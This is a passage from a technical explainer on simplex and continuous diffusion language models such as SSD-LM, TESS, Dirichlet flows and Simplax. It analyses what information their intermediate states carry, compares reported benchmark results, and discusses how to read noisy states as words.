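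The notation in TESS 2 doesn't resolve this, because Tae and colleagues use one symbol both for the re-projected vector and for the output they pass to a reward model when steering the text. Steering needs the raw logits, because the reward model makes small changes to the scores, which usually don't change the top choice. The code should resolve the question. hamishivi has published the TESS 2 pipeline folder in *tess-2-demo*, and it contains a file named simplex_ddpm.py.

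The difference is large even in the five-word example. Suppose the network predicts 0.654 for "tea" and 0.241 for "coffee", and greedy re-projection chooses "tea". With the same noise as in the earlier example, where $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64, the next input would be one of the two averages below.

| Token | Noisy state alone | Average with the raw prediction | Average with the re-projected prediction |
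|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.971 | 0.812 | 0.985 |
| coffee | 0.022 | 0.131 | 0.011 |
| milk | 0.003 | 0.046 | 0.001 |
| rain | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| of | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

With the raw prediction, most of the 0.131 for "coffee" comes from the network's estimate. Re-projecting the prediction leaves only 0.011, nearly all of it from noise, and loses the information that the network scored "coffee" higher than "rain".

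In the re-projected case, both paths carry the same token, so the limit stays at 15.6 bits per position. Self-conditioning would still help, because the second copy has no noise. Halfway through the process, the noisy state carries at most 2.9 bits about the token, and the clean copy could supply the rest. This may partly explain why TESS needs so few steps.

Without self-conditioning, TESS's score for simplifying sentences fell from 54.2 to 44.1. Either a clean copy of the token or a full distribution could explain that drop, so we can't tell from it which version TESS uses.

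In both versions, the network receives only the most recent prediction, so an older result survives only if every later prediction reproduces it. With raw predictions, a second choice such as "coffee" could survive this way for many steps without ever becoming the chosen token, whereas with re-projected predictions it would have to become the top choice to reach the next step.

### From a distribution to a soft embedding

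Even when the whole predicted distribution enters this second path, the network receives only the soft embedding $Ep$, where $p$ is the distribution and $E$ is the table of token embeddings. In RoBERTa-large, the network behind SSD-LM, this reduces 50,265 probabilities to 1,024 numbers.

A change to $p$ is invisible to the network if it leaves all 1,024 numbers as they were. The probabilities must also still add up to 1, which makes 1,025 conditions on 50,265 quantities. That leaves at least

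$$50{,}265 - 1{,}025 = 49{,}240$$

independent ways to change the distribution without changing the input. Because softmax gives every token some probability, each of these changes is possible if it is small enough.

The five-word example has two such changes, because five probabilities can vary while three quantities must stay fixed, namely the two embedding entries and the total probability. One change takes probability from "milk" and divides it equally between "tea" and "coffee". "Milk" could fall from 0.089 to zero, with "tea" rising to about 0.698 and "coffee" to about 0.285, and the soft embedding would still be (3.92, 1.61). The other change removes "rain", raises "of" by 0.006 and "coffee" by 0.027, and lowers "tea" by 0.021.

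The same calculation gives the following figures for the other models. TESS used the smaller RoBERTa-base in its text-generation experiments, and TESS 2 used the first version of Mistral 7B for its main conversion.

| Model | Vocabulary | Embedding entries | Independent changes that leave the input the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM | 50,265 | 1,024 | At least 49,240 |
| TESS | 50,265 | 768 | At least 49,496 |
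| TESS 2 | 32,000 | 4,096 | At least 27,903 |
| DiffusionGemma (hybrid) | 262,144 | 2,816 | At least 259,327 |

Anyone with the full distribution $p$ and the model's weights can compute $Ep$, so they have everything that this path carries. They also have a great deal that the network never receives, so finding a pattern among the improbable words doesn't show that the network can use it. A simple first check is to compute the soft embedding with and without the pattern and see whether it changes.

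In principle, the 1,024 numbers in a soft embedding could still preserve information about far more candidates than a display of the top eight would show. Suppose no token embedding is a weighted average of 1,024 others, where weights may be negative but must sum to 1. Then two different distributions that each cover at most 512 tokens always have different soft embeddings, at least in exact arithmetic.

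A token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes only a ten-thousandth of its embedding, which rounding or noise could easily hide. A thousand such tokens can have a larger effect if their embeddings point in similar directions, but otherwise they mostly cancel out.

In TESS, the averaging step also mixes the prediction with noise before the network receives it. Someone reading the intermediate states can avoid this problem by saving the two distributions separately.

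The soft embedding can store much more information than a token. In TESS it has 768 entries, which at a common precision of 16 bits each could hold 12,288 bits per position, nearly 800 times as much as one token. The network may use only a tiny fraction of that capacity.

### Samplers that keep the old state

SSD-LM replaces its noisy state at every step, whereas the usual samplers for images carry the old noise forward. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues give the update for one of them, usually called DDIM, in their account of earlier work:

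$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the network's estimate of the clean data. The fraction is the noise that the current state must contain if that estimate is right.

Half-way through a run of 1,000 steps on the cosine schedule, the formula works out as

$$x_{t-1} \approx 0.998\,x_t + 0.0022\,\hat x_0.$$

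Each step keeps nearly all of the old state. At the half-way point, the state contains the starting noise with a weight of 0.707 and a weighted sum of every prediction so far. At the same point in SSD-LM, the state contains just as much noise, but all of it is new, and only the latest chosen token remains from the earlier steps.

A state that carries over from step to step can accumulate small preferences. Suppose the clean data are one-hot vectors, and the network gives "coffee" a probability of 0.241 at every step in the first half of the process. Those contributions add up to 0.17 in the "coffee" entry, even if "tea" is always the most probable token. If each prediction were re-projected to a single token, the state would still hold a weighted tally of the tokens chosen so far, whereas SSD-LM keeps only the last one.

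The network may not be able to make much use of the 0.17, because the starting noise in the same entry has a standard deviation of 0.707. A reader who has saved the starting noise can subtract it exactly, but the network doesn't receive it separately. The network also receives the state through softmax and a soft embedding. But a difference that has no effect on the input at one step stays in the state and can affect the input later, once the other entries change.

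Flows also carry their current state into the next step. Halfway through 100 equal steps, a flow that moves in a straight line from noise to data computes its next vector as 98 per cent of the current vector plus 2 per cent of the predicted clean one. Some other models add noise at each step without erasing the current state. *Lifting Discrete Diffusion to the Probability Simplex* (2023) describes generation as a stochastic differential equation, which adds a small directed change and a small amount of new noise to the current state at each instant.

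A log of chosen tokens is not enough to follow any of these samplers, because the next step depends on the whole vector. With SSD-LM's vocabulary, the vector at each position has 50,265 numbers, or about 804,000 bits at 16 bits per number.

In the main text of the TESS paper, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues have the sampler treat its prediction as if it were the true text and corrupt it again as in training, which implies a new draw of noise at each step, as in SSD-LM. Tae and colleagues describe TESS 2 in the same way. An appendix to the TESS paper could suggest otherwise, because it derives the update from a formula that contains the network's estimate of the noise, which would preserve the old state.

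### What crosses in each model

The bounds in the table are calculated from the models' designs, not reported by their developers. Where the network receives a soft embedding of a full distribution, the bound assumes 16 bits per number.

| Model or sampler | What crosses at each position | Form in which the network receives it | Upper bound per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM, greedy or sampling | One token | Soft embedding, under new noise | 15.6 bits |
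| SSD-LM, multi-hot | A set of tokens without weights | Soft embedding, under new noise | 44.3 bits for three tokens, 134.4 for ten |
| SSD-2 | One token and the predicted distribution | Sum of two soft embeddings, with noise on the token only | 16 bits per embedding entry |
| TESS, if it feeds back the re-projected prediction | One token, in two copies | One soft embedding of a noisy and a clean copy | 15.6 bits |
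| TESS, if it feeds back the raw prediction | One token and the predicted distribution | One soft embedding of their average, with noise on the token | 12,288 bits |
| TESS 2, re-projected | One token, in two copies | As in TESS | 15.0 bits |
| TESS 2, raw | One token and the predicted distribution | As in TESS | 65,536 bits |
| DiffusionGemma (hybrid) | One sampled token and a summary of the predicted distribution | The token and a soft embedding | 18 bits for the token and 45,056 for the embedding |
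| DDIM or a deterministic flow, with SSD-LM's vocabulary | The whole continuous vector | Depends on the model; a soft embedding in an SSD-LM-style network | About 804,000 bits |

These differences limit how far findings about DiffusionGemma apply to simplex diffusion proper. SSD-2 is the closest match because it also passes a token and a soft embedding of the full prediction. TESS and TESS 2 are comparable only if they feed back raw predictions. An experiment on the less probable words in DiffusionGemma's soft embedding has no counterpart in SSD-LM, which doesn't pass those words to the next step unless multi-hot re-projection includes them.

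## How do models that move on the simplex itself differ from models that add noise to logits?

SSD-LM and TESS add Gaussian noise to logits and then apply softmax, so their networks receive a point on the simplex, but the sampler works on the logits. Other researchers have moved the noise, the state or the whole path onto the simplex. Depending on the model, an intermediate state may be a noised copy of one token, a shrinking list of candidates, or a mixture that moves towards a corner. These differences affect how a state can be read, because its largest entries may show what the network expects or only where the noise fell.

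### Random motion on the simplex

Richemond, Dieleman and Doucet (2022), in *Categorical SDEs with Simplex Diffusion*, replaced Gaussian noise on logits with the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross process. Economists use this process to model interest rates, which fluctuate but in this model never fall below zero. Each token $i$ gets one such quantity, $Y^i$, which changes according to

$$dY^i = b(\alpha_i - Y^i)\,dt + \sqrt{2bY^i}\;dW^i.$$

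The first term pulls $Y^i$ towards a long-run level $\alpha_i$ at speed $b$. The second adds random motion, which fades as $Y^i$ approaches zero. Dividing each $Y^i$ by the sum of them all gives a vocabulary distribution.

Suppose "tea" starts at 1, the other four words in the earlier example start at 0, and every long-run level is 1. When the pull has closed half the gap, the other four words average 0.5 each and "tea" still averages 1, so "tea" has about a third of the total. In a vocabulary of 50,000, the other words would add up to about 25,000 at that point, compared with 1 for "tea".

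Eventually, the result settles into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random points from the simplex. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter per token. A token's average probability is its parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, and a larger sum keeps the draws closer to the average. If all the parameters are 1, every point on the simplex is equally likely.

*Diffusion on the Probability Simplex* (2023) points out the drawback that the state follows a Dirichlet distribution only in this limit. Gaussian noise on logits is more convenient because the softmax of the noisy logits follows a logistic-normal distribution at every noise level.

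Richemond and colleagues didn't train a language model, but they drew noised vectors and checked where the true token ranked. The ranks had an extremely heavy tail, especially in high dimensions, so the true token sometimes ranked very low.

### Dirichlet flows

Stark and colleagues' Dirichlet flow matching (2024) uses a Dirichlet at every noise level instead of only at the end. Deschenaux, Galashov and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Diffusion Models*, write its corruption as

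$$P_t \sim \text{Dir}(\mathbf{1} + h_t\, e_{x_0}),$$

where $e_{x_0}$ is the corner for the true token and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The number $h_t$ is 0 for pure noise and grows without limit as the text becomes clean. To generate text, the sampler draws a random point on the simplex and moves it in many small steps, with a velocity computed from the network's predictions. It adds no further noise.

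With five words and $h_t = 5$, the true word, "tea", has parameter 6 and the others have 1, so "tea" gets a probability of 0.6 on average. With 50,000 words, the same setting gives it an average of 0.00012. At $h_t = 11$, the true word in this larger vocabulary ranks first in about half of all draws, even though its average probability is only 0.00024.

### Why a noisy state is not a belief

Richemond and colleagues warn that reading a noised vector as a set of probabilities helps intuition but "is not rigorous". The probability of each clean token, given the noised vector, is a nonlinear function of that vector. For the Dirichlet path, Bayes' rule gives it a simple form:

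$$p(x_0 = i \mid P_t) \;\propto\; p(i)\,\big(P_{t,i}\big)^{h_t}.$$

Here $p(i)$ is the probability of token $i$ given the surrounding text. The table applies the formula to one noisy state at three noise levels, using the earlier probabilities for "She drank her ___" as $p(i)$.

| Token | From context | Noisy state | Belief at $h_t = 0.1$ | At $h_t = 1$ | At $h_t = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.654 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
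| coffee | 0.241 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| milk | 0.089 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| rain | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| of | 0.004 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

"Coffee" has the largest entry in the state, but it is the most likely word only when there is little noise. "Rain" has the third-largest entry but is never likely. The same state can therefore support different beliefs, depending on the noise level and the context.

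A network that minimises cross-entropy learns to output the probability of each clean token given the noisy state. So in Dirichlet flow matching, as in SSD-LM, the predicted distribution is a better guide than the noisy state to the network's estimate of the clean tokens.

### Curved paths

Two methods from 2024, statistical flow matching (Cheng, Li and colleagues) and Fisher flow matching (Davis, Kessler and colleagues), changed the path that models take across the simplex. Both use the Fisher–Rao metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by how easily one could tell them apart from samples.

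If we take the square root of every probability, the squares of the new numbers add up to 1, so the simplex becomes part of the surface of a sphere. The shortest Fisher–Rao path between two distributions is an arc on that sphere. Halfway from the even distribution to the "tea" corner, "tea" has a probability of 0.60 on the straight path and 0.72 on the arc.

The state means much the same on either route. It is a mixture that starts at a random point and moves towards a corner as the predictions become more definite. Its largest entries mostly reflect the starting point early on and the accumulated predictions later.

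### A shrinking list of candidates

Song and colleagues considered these paths too complicated to scale, so their Shortlisting Model uses a list of candidate tokens instead. The clean list contains only the true token, and corruption adds other tokens at random until the list contains the whole vocabulary. The expected length at time $t$ is $n(t) = V^{t/T}$, so with a vocabulary of 50,000, about 224 candidates remain halfway through generation.

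To generate text, the sampler starts with every token on the list and removes some at each step. A candidate to which the network gives probability $p_i$ stays on the list with probability

$$p_i + (1-p_i)\,\frac{n(t-1)-1}{n(t)-1}.$$

Suppose the list is "tea", "coffee" and "milk", with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the expected length is about to fall from three to two. The fraction is then one half, so "tea" stays with probability 0.83, "coffee" with 0.62 and "milk" with 0.55. A token that leaves the list can't return, because the network may give probability only to tokens still on it.

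Most tokens on the list are there by chance, even though it looks like a set of plausible words. In training, the half-way list contains the true token and about 223 others that have nothing to do with the context. In generation, a token with almost no predicted probability still stays on the list whenever the fraction in the formula allows it. A token's absence is therefore more informative than its presence, because an absent token can no longer appear in the text. The list also has no order, so there are no top tokens to print.

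Song and colleagues tested the model mainly on small vocabularies, with 27 characters in text8 and four letters in DNA. The promoter test measures the error in the predicted activity of generated DNA, and the enhancer tests measure the distance between generated and real sequences. Lower values are better in every column.

| Model | text8 (bits per character) | DNA promoters | Enhancers, human melanoma | Enhancers, fly brain |
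|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting Model | 1.38 | 0.0265 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Statistical flow matching | 1.39 | – | – | – |
| Fisher flow matching | – | 0.029 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Dirichlet flow matching | – | 0.034 | 5.3 | 15.1 |
| Autoregressive | 1.23 | 0.034 | 35.4 | 25.7 |

Song and colleagues say that their model performs best on enhancers without cell-type labels, but Fisher flow matching has the lower score on fly brain. They also trained a 38-million-parameter version for proteins, which they say is better than the 150-million-parameter protein model ESM2. On OpenWebText, they report better text than earlier simplex methods but worse likelihood than advanced autoregressive models.

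Learning stalled from the start with the original training objective, probably because the gradients were too small. Song and colleagues replaced that objective with cross-entropy, the loss that SSD-LM already used.

### Simplex Diffusion Models

In Dirichlet flow matching, the single number $h_t$ controls both how close the average state is to the corner and how widely the draws scatter around it. Deschenaux and colleagues separate these two effects:

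$$P_t \sim \text{Dir}\big(c_t\,(\alpha_t\, e_{x_0} + (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the even distribution. The average state moves from $\pi$ to the true token's corner as $\alpha_t$ rises from 0 to 1, and the concentration $c_t$ controls how widely states scatter around that average. If $c_t$ is very large, the state stays so close to its average that it reveals the true token. If $c_t$ is very small, the state is pushed into a corner, and the model becomes an ordinary discrete diffusion model that substitutes random tokens.

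One of their settings for mathematics problems keeps $c_t$ between 1 and 4. If $c_t$ is 2 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the true token's probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Three random tokens hold about 90 per cent of the remaining probability on average. A printout might therefore show the true token, "tea", at 0.5, followed by two unrelated words at 0.3 and 0.1 that come entirely from the noise.

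Each generation step has four parts:

1. The network predicts a distribution for the clean token, and the sampler draws one token from it.
2. The sampler multiplies each entry of the old state by a random factor and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1.
3. It draws a new random point, mostly near the corner of the sampled token.
4. It mixes the altered old state with the new point in a random proportion.

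A setting called churn controls how much of the old state the sampler keeps. In one version with zero churn, the new state is a mixture of the old state and the corner of the sampled token. For example, if the old state is (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and keeps a weight of 0.8, and the sampler draws "tea", the new state is (0.44, 0.32, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08). Over many steps, the state becomes a weighted average of the sampled tokens' corners. With a churn of 1, the sampler discards the old state and adds fresh noise to the token it has just drawn.

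Deschenaux and colleagues motivate the model by its ability to carry uncertainty from one step to the next, whereas discrete diffusion discards that uncertainty. But their best results without self-conditioning come from a churn of 1, where the state passes on only a noised copy of one sampled token, as in SSD-LM with sampling. At 512 steps and a sampling temperature of 1, accuracy on GSM8K was 45.8 per cent with a churn of 1 and 12.6 per cent with zero churn. Carrying uncertainty in the state therefore can't explain the higher accuracy.

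They trained this model, which has 167.9 million parameters, on TinyGSM, which contains 11.8 million synthetic mathematics problems with solutions written as Python programs. They tested it on GSM8K by running one generated program per problem. At a temperature of 0.1, the model solved 49.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 45.8 per cent for masked diffusion with self-conditioning and 62.6 per cent for an autoregressive model. At a temperature of 1, they give the best rival's score as 36.8 per cent in one place and 45.8 per cent in another, and the second figure would tie with their model's score.

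A version distilled to eight steps solved 32.1 per cent, compared with 21.4 per cent for a distilled discrete model with 128 steps. The eight-step version's programs were much less varied than those of the original model at 512 steps, with a diversity score of 17.5 against 35.3. On Sudoku, a model with 28.6 million parameters and self-conditioning solved 99.1 per cent of puzzles, compared with 99.3 per cent for the best discrete model and 76.7 per cent for Dirichlet flow matching.

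On OpenWebText, their 64-step samples had a perplexity of 17.0, compared with 15.2 for real text, and the same variety of words. This took several adjustments to the sampler, and a penalty on repeated words helped most. Similar adjustments brought masked, uniform and autoregressive models to a comparable level, and Deschenaux and colleagues conclude that the test may no longer be valid for small models.

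### A simplex state beside an ordinary token

Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, kept an ordinary discrete diffusion model and added a simplex state to it. Their model, Simplax, has a token $z_t$ and a vocabulary distribution $w_t$ at each position. The network receives only the token. The sampler uses the distribution when it chooses the next token, and then replaces it with

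$$w_s = \frac{z_s + \eta\,\hat p_s}{1+\eta},$$

where $z_s$ is the new token's corner and $\hat p_s$ is the network's prediction mixed with the even distribution. In their main experiments $\eta$ is 0.01, so the new token holds at least 99 per cent of the state and the prediction shares the last 1 per cent.

That last 1 per cent affects the text. The update formulas imply that if the network makes the same prediction twice in a row, the sampler takes an ordinary discrete step 99 per cent of the time and redraws the token from $\hat p_s$ the other 1 per cent. Over 1,024 steps, each position would get about ten extra chances to change. The small probabilities in this state come from a prediction, unlike the random words in Deschenaux and colleagues' noisy states. But they can affect the network only by changing which token the sampler picks.

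Sakurai and colleagues also tested Simplax on Sudoku. They trained it only on puzzles with 30 clues, and it had the highest accuracy of the models they compared at every clue count, down to 17, the fewest that can determine a unique solution.

### Flows towards one-hot vectors

Another group of models starts outside the simplex, from a vector of Gaussian noise, and moves in a straight line towards a corner. In training, the state is again a noised copy of one token, $(1-\gamma)X_0 + \gamma X_1$, where $X_0$ is the noise, $X_1$ is the true token's one-hot vector and $\gamma$ rises from 0 to 1.

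During generation, the true token is unknown, so the state moves towards the network's predictions instead. Davis and colleagues show that the state equals $(1-\gamma)X_0 + \gamma \hat Y$, where $\hat Y$ is a weighted average of all the predictions so far.

But the network has little experience of such mixtures. Near the end of the path, training shows it states that are almost exactly at a corner, whereas in generation $\hat Y$ stays inside the simplex. Davis and colleagues' correction, DoubleCat, replaces the true corner in training with a point on the way to it:

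$$Y = (1-\kappa)\,Y_0 + \kappa\, X_1,$$

where $Y_0$ is a random point on the simplex and $\kappa$ rises from 0 to 1. If $\kappa$ is 0.6, the true word is "tea" and $Y_0$ is (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1), the network trains on (0.64, 0.12, 0.08, 0.12, 0.04) with Gaussian noise on top.

After training on TinyGSM, an ordinary one-hot flow solved at most 4.4 per cent of GSM8K problems in 256 steps. Self-conditioning raised this to 8.3 per cent and DoubleCat to 14.8 per cent, or 16.0 per cent when the sampler left out the extra simplex noise. The share of programs that referred to a nonexistent variable fell from 48 to 30 per cent. An ordinary one-hot flow therefore carries a mixture between steps but handles it badly, so finding several candidates in its state is weak evidence that the network is using them.

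Davis and colleagues also show that, late in the process, a very small change in an undecided state can greatly change the prediction. Suppose the context and the state both favour "tea" and "coffee" equally, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Raising the "tea" entry by 0.0001 and lowering "coffee" by the same amount would move an ideal network's probability for "tea" from 0.50 to 0.88. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same change would barely affect the probability. In both cases, the state would look the same before and after the change if displayed to three decimal places.

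Potaptchik, Yim and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Flow Maps*, train a network to cover a long stretch of such a path in one jump. With time running from noise at 0 to text at 1, a jump from time $s$ to time $t$ mixes the old state with a second vector, $\psi$:

$$\text{new state} = (1-\lambda)\,\text{old state} + \lambda\,\psi, \qquad \lambda = \frac{t-s}{1-s}.$$

The vector $\psi$ is a weighted average of the predictions that the flow would make between $s$ and $t$. It is always a vocabulary distribution, so the network can produce it with softmax and learn it with cross-entropy and a related loss. A jump from $s = 0.5$ to $t = 0.75$ gives the old state and $\psi$ equal weight.

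Potaptchik and colleagues report that their method generates better text in few steps than other accelerated methods on LM1B, a collection of news sentences. Each jump replaces many small steps, so there are fewer intermediate states to inspect, and none if the model goes from noise to text in a single jump.

### What the largest entries show

The table describes the state during generation, which can differ from the states that the network sees in training.

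| Model | State at one position | What its largest entries show |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-LM; Simplex Diffusion Models with a churn of 1 | A noised copy of one chosen token | Mostly noise at first, later the chosen token |
| Simplex Diffusion Models with zero churn | A mixture of the random start and the sampled tokens | Which tokens the sampler has drawn, once the start has faded |
| Dirichlet and Fisher–Rao flows | A mixture that moves from a random point towards a corner | The starting point at first, later the accumulated predictions |
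| Shortlisting Model | An unordered list that gets shorter | Nothing, because all the entries on the list are equal |
| Simplax | A token with a faint copy of the prediction | The current token, then the network's alternatives |
| One-hot flows and DoubleCat | Gaussian noise plus an average of past predictions | Noise until late, unless the reader subtracts it |

None of these families has a raw state that a reader can treat as the network's current prediction throughout generation. Simplax comes closest, but the faint copy of the prediction in its state is always from the previous step.

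### Do these models work with large vocabularies?

*LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's simplex is too large and sparse for diffusion to work well, and that embeddings avoid the problem. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman also says that keeping the state on the simplex adds complexity and doesn't seem to scale well to large vocabularies. He notes that most of the successes of this approach have been in biology, where DNA has four letters and proteins use about 22 amino acids.

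A related objection is that one-hot flows require a lot of computation. Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2026), in *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows*, point out that modern vocabularies often have 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and that a one-hot flow must multiply a vector of that length by the whole embedding table at every position. With 50,000 tokens and 768-dimensional embeddings, this takes 38.4 million multiplications per position, whereas an ordinary token needs only a lookup. Their model, S-FLM, avoids this by rotating embeddings on a sphere.

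Sakurai and colleagues compared several of these methods on OpenWebText. The table gives the perplexity of the generated text at three step counts, and the time each method took to generate 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps. Word variety was similar across the models at that setting.

| Model | 16 steps | 128 steps | 1,024 steps | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplax | 98.7 | 63.4 | 52.6 | 48.4 |
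| Uniform discrete diffusion | 186.0 | 62.9 | 59.2 | 44.5 |
| Masked discrete diffusion | 117.9 | 65.4 | 55.1 | 35.4 |
| One-hot flow (Lee and colleagues, 2026) | 259.5 | 112.0 | 125.6 | 57.0 |
| LangFlow | 115.1 | 60.2 | 68.3 | 75.3 |
| S-FLM | 124.6 | 103.4 | 108.5 | 80.5 |
| Autoregressive | – | – | 22.8 | 8.5 |

The one-hot flow did worst at both 16 and 1,024 steps, which supports the objection. But Simplax matched or beat the discrete models at 1,024 steps with the same large vocabulary, and its perplexity fell to 42.8 when it started from the weights of a trained uniform model. The two embedding methods were the slowest here, so their saving in training didn't carry over to generation. The ranking depends on the test, since Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 36.5 for LangFlow on the same dataset.

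The most serious objection is weak performance on math problems. Deschenaux and Gulcehre report that earlier one-hot flows trained on TinyGSM solved less than 1 per cent of GSM8K problems, even though such models had matched autoregressive ones on perplexity. S-FLM solved about 12 per cent when it followed the whole predicted distribution and about 18 per cent when it followed only the most probable token. Discrete models solved 33 to 36 per cent at low temperature.

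Later results make it unlikely that the simplex itself is the obstacle. The table groups the scores by who ran the test, because training and sampling differ between papers.

| Test run by | Model | GSM8K (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Deschenaux and Gulcehre | Earlier one-hot flows | Below 1 |
| | S-FLM | 12–18 |
| | Discrete diffusion, low temperature | 33–36 |
| Davis and colleagues | One-hot flow | 4.4 |
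| | DoubleCat | 16.0 |
| | SemiCat | 32.9 |
| | Uniform discrete diffusion | 33.7 |
| Deschenaux and colleagues | Simplex Diffusion Model | 49.0 |
| | Masked diffusion with self-conditioning | 45.8 |

SemiCat differs from DoubleCat only in that each position switches from its noisy vector to the clean token at a random time in training, so the network can rely on part of the text. With the usual longer training, an adaptive noise schedule and a confidence-guided sampler, it reached 49.9 per cent. Davis and colleagues also trained a version with 1.7 billion parameters, which beat discrete diffusion on four of six likelihood tests. Deschenaux and colleagues acknowledge that their own models are small and that the results may not hold at larger scales.

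Several of these improvements come from using less of the simplex. SemiCat includes clean tokens in its network's input, and Simplax gives its network only clean tokens. Deschenaux and colleagues' most accurate model gives its network only the most probable token of the noisy state, plus the network's previous prediction through self-conditioning. It solved 50.2 per cent of GSM8K problems in 512 steps and 57.0 per cent in about 8,000. Less probable tokens can still influence later steps, but only through the previous prediction.

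## What does a reader see when a state is turned into words?

To turn an intermediate state of SSD-LM, TESS or TESS 2 into words, a reader has to choose between the noisy state and the predicted distribution, and choose a rule for reducing tens of thousands of entries to a few. The noisy state's top words are mostly random for about the first 70 per cent of the process, while the predicted distribution's top words are the network's predictions of the text.

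### Reading the noisy state

Suppose the sampler has just chosen "tea" and built its k-logit representation, with K = 5 and RoBERTa's 50,265 tokens. The figures here are calculated from these settings and SSD-LM's noise schedule, and are not results from Han and colleagues. Before any noise is added, "tea" has a probability of only 0.305, because the many other tokens share the rest. With the 32,000 tokens of TESS 2, it would be 0.41. A reader who took these numbers for the model's confidence would think the word was still uncertain, although the sampler had already chosen it. Pure noise typically gives a top probability of about the same size, so that number alone doesn't show whether the state contains a word.

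Between these extremes, the result depends on how far the chosen token's entry stands above the rest. Halfway through the schedule, the gap is twice the standard deviation of the noise. When the chosen token's own noise is at its median, each of the 50,264 rivals has a 2.3 per cent chance of exceeding the token's entry, so about 1,100 of them should. The average calculated earlier is higher because an unlucky draw can push the token down by tens of thousands of places.

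| Steps completed | $\bar\alpha_t$ | Median rank of the chosen token | Chance that it ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.15 | About 10,000 | Below 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.50 | About 1,100 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 0.65 | About 150 | 8% |
| 70% | 0.79 | 3 | 38% |
| 75% | 0.85 | 1 | 72% |
| 80% | 0.90 | 1 | 97% |

The chosen token is more likely than not to rank first only in the last 28 per cent of the steps, once $\bar\alpha_t$ has reached about 0.82. Half-way through the steps, the top-ranked token has about 13 per cent of the probability, while the chosen token typically has about 0.006 per cent.

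The half-way state can still carry up to 2.9 bits about the token. Suppose the surrounding text has narrowed the position to "tea" or "coffee", with equal odds. The network can compare just these two entries, even if a thousand unrelated words rank above them, and the larger one will be right 92 per cent of the time. This information is useful only to someone who already knows which entries to compare.

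The best use of the noisy state follows the same rule as in Dirichlet flows: multiply each token's probability from context by its softmax probability in the state, raised to the power $h_t$. Here the exponent is

$$h_t = \frac{2\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}{K(1-\bar\alpha_t)}.$$

At K = 5, $h_t$ is 0.57 halfway through, reaches 1 only near $\bar\alpha_t = 0.67$, and is 3.8 when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.9. Softmax overstates the evidence in the state before $h_t$ reaches 1 and understates it afterwards, which is why even a clean "tea" gets a probability of only 0.305.

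### SSD-LM's printed trajectory

Han and colleagues printed one run of SSD-LM in an appendix. The prompt is a news passage about a spacecraft that will plunge into Saturn's atmosphere, and the model writes the next 25 tokens in 2,500 steps. For ten of those steps, the appendix lists the top word at each position, both in the predicted distribution and in the noisy state that the sampler builds from it.

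At the first step, the predicted words are little more than "of the to the the the". The network has only the prompt and noise as input, and when many words are possible at a position, a common one is the safest guess. By step 1,300 of the countdown, nearly half-way, the predictions include "mission", "moons" and "Cassini", the name of the spacecraft. The noisy state at the same step includes "basketball", "squid", "Weapon" and "jihadist", so a keyword filter applied to noisy states would wrongly flag this passage about astronomy.

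The table shows at how many positions the two top words match and, for comparison, how many chosen tokens should rank first according to the calculation above.

| Countdown | Steps completed | Positions that agree, out of 25 | Expected from the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 64% | 1 | 4 |
| 800 | 68% | 11 | 7 |
| 700 | 72% | 12 | 13 |
| 600 | 76% | 21 | 20 |
| 500 | 80% | 25 | 24 |

One run can't confirm the calculation precisely, and the two columns measure slightly different things. The sampler draws its token at random from the predicted distribution, so the chosen token can differ from the top prediction. At 700, for example, the network's top word for the last position is "how", but the top word in the noisy state is "what". The sampler may well have chosen "what", since noise alone would usually have put an unrelated word on top, but the appendix doesn't list the chosen tokens.

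The predicted text is readable earlier than the noisy state, but it isn't final. At step 700, it has someone "finally see the planet's relatively small atmosphere". At step 600, scientists will "better study the effects of Grand Impact", and by step 500 they will "better see the interior of its atmosphere". The second change came when 21 of the 25 words were already visible in the noisy state. Han and colleagues report no change between step 500 and the end, but the last row has "observations" where the row for step 500 has "understanding".

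Earlier drafts also contain fragments such as "iniini" and "Cass Cassini". The tokenizer splits "Cassini" into "Cass" and "ini", and the network seems to have predicted the name but not its exact position. When only the top token at each position is printed, that uncertainty appears as repeated pieces of the name. Engels and colleagues observed the same pattern in DiffusionGemma.

For TESS 2, Tae and colleagues plotted the top word's probability at every position and step as the model continued "When I talk about music, I". The text had mostly settled after about 60 of the 100 steps, and the later part of the text sometimes settled before the earlier part. After 60 steps, by the same calculation with 32,000 tokens, the chosen token would rank first in the noisy state at only about one position in eleven. The main text of the TESS paper, by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, evaluates finished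 outputs and doesn't examine intermediate states.

### Five ways to read a prediction

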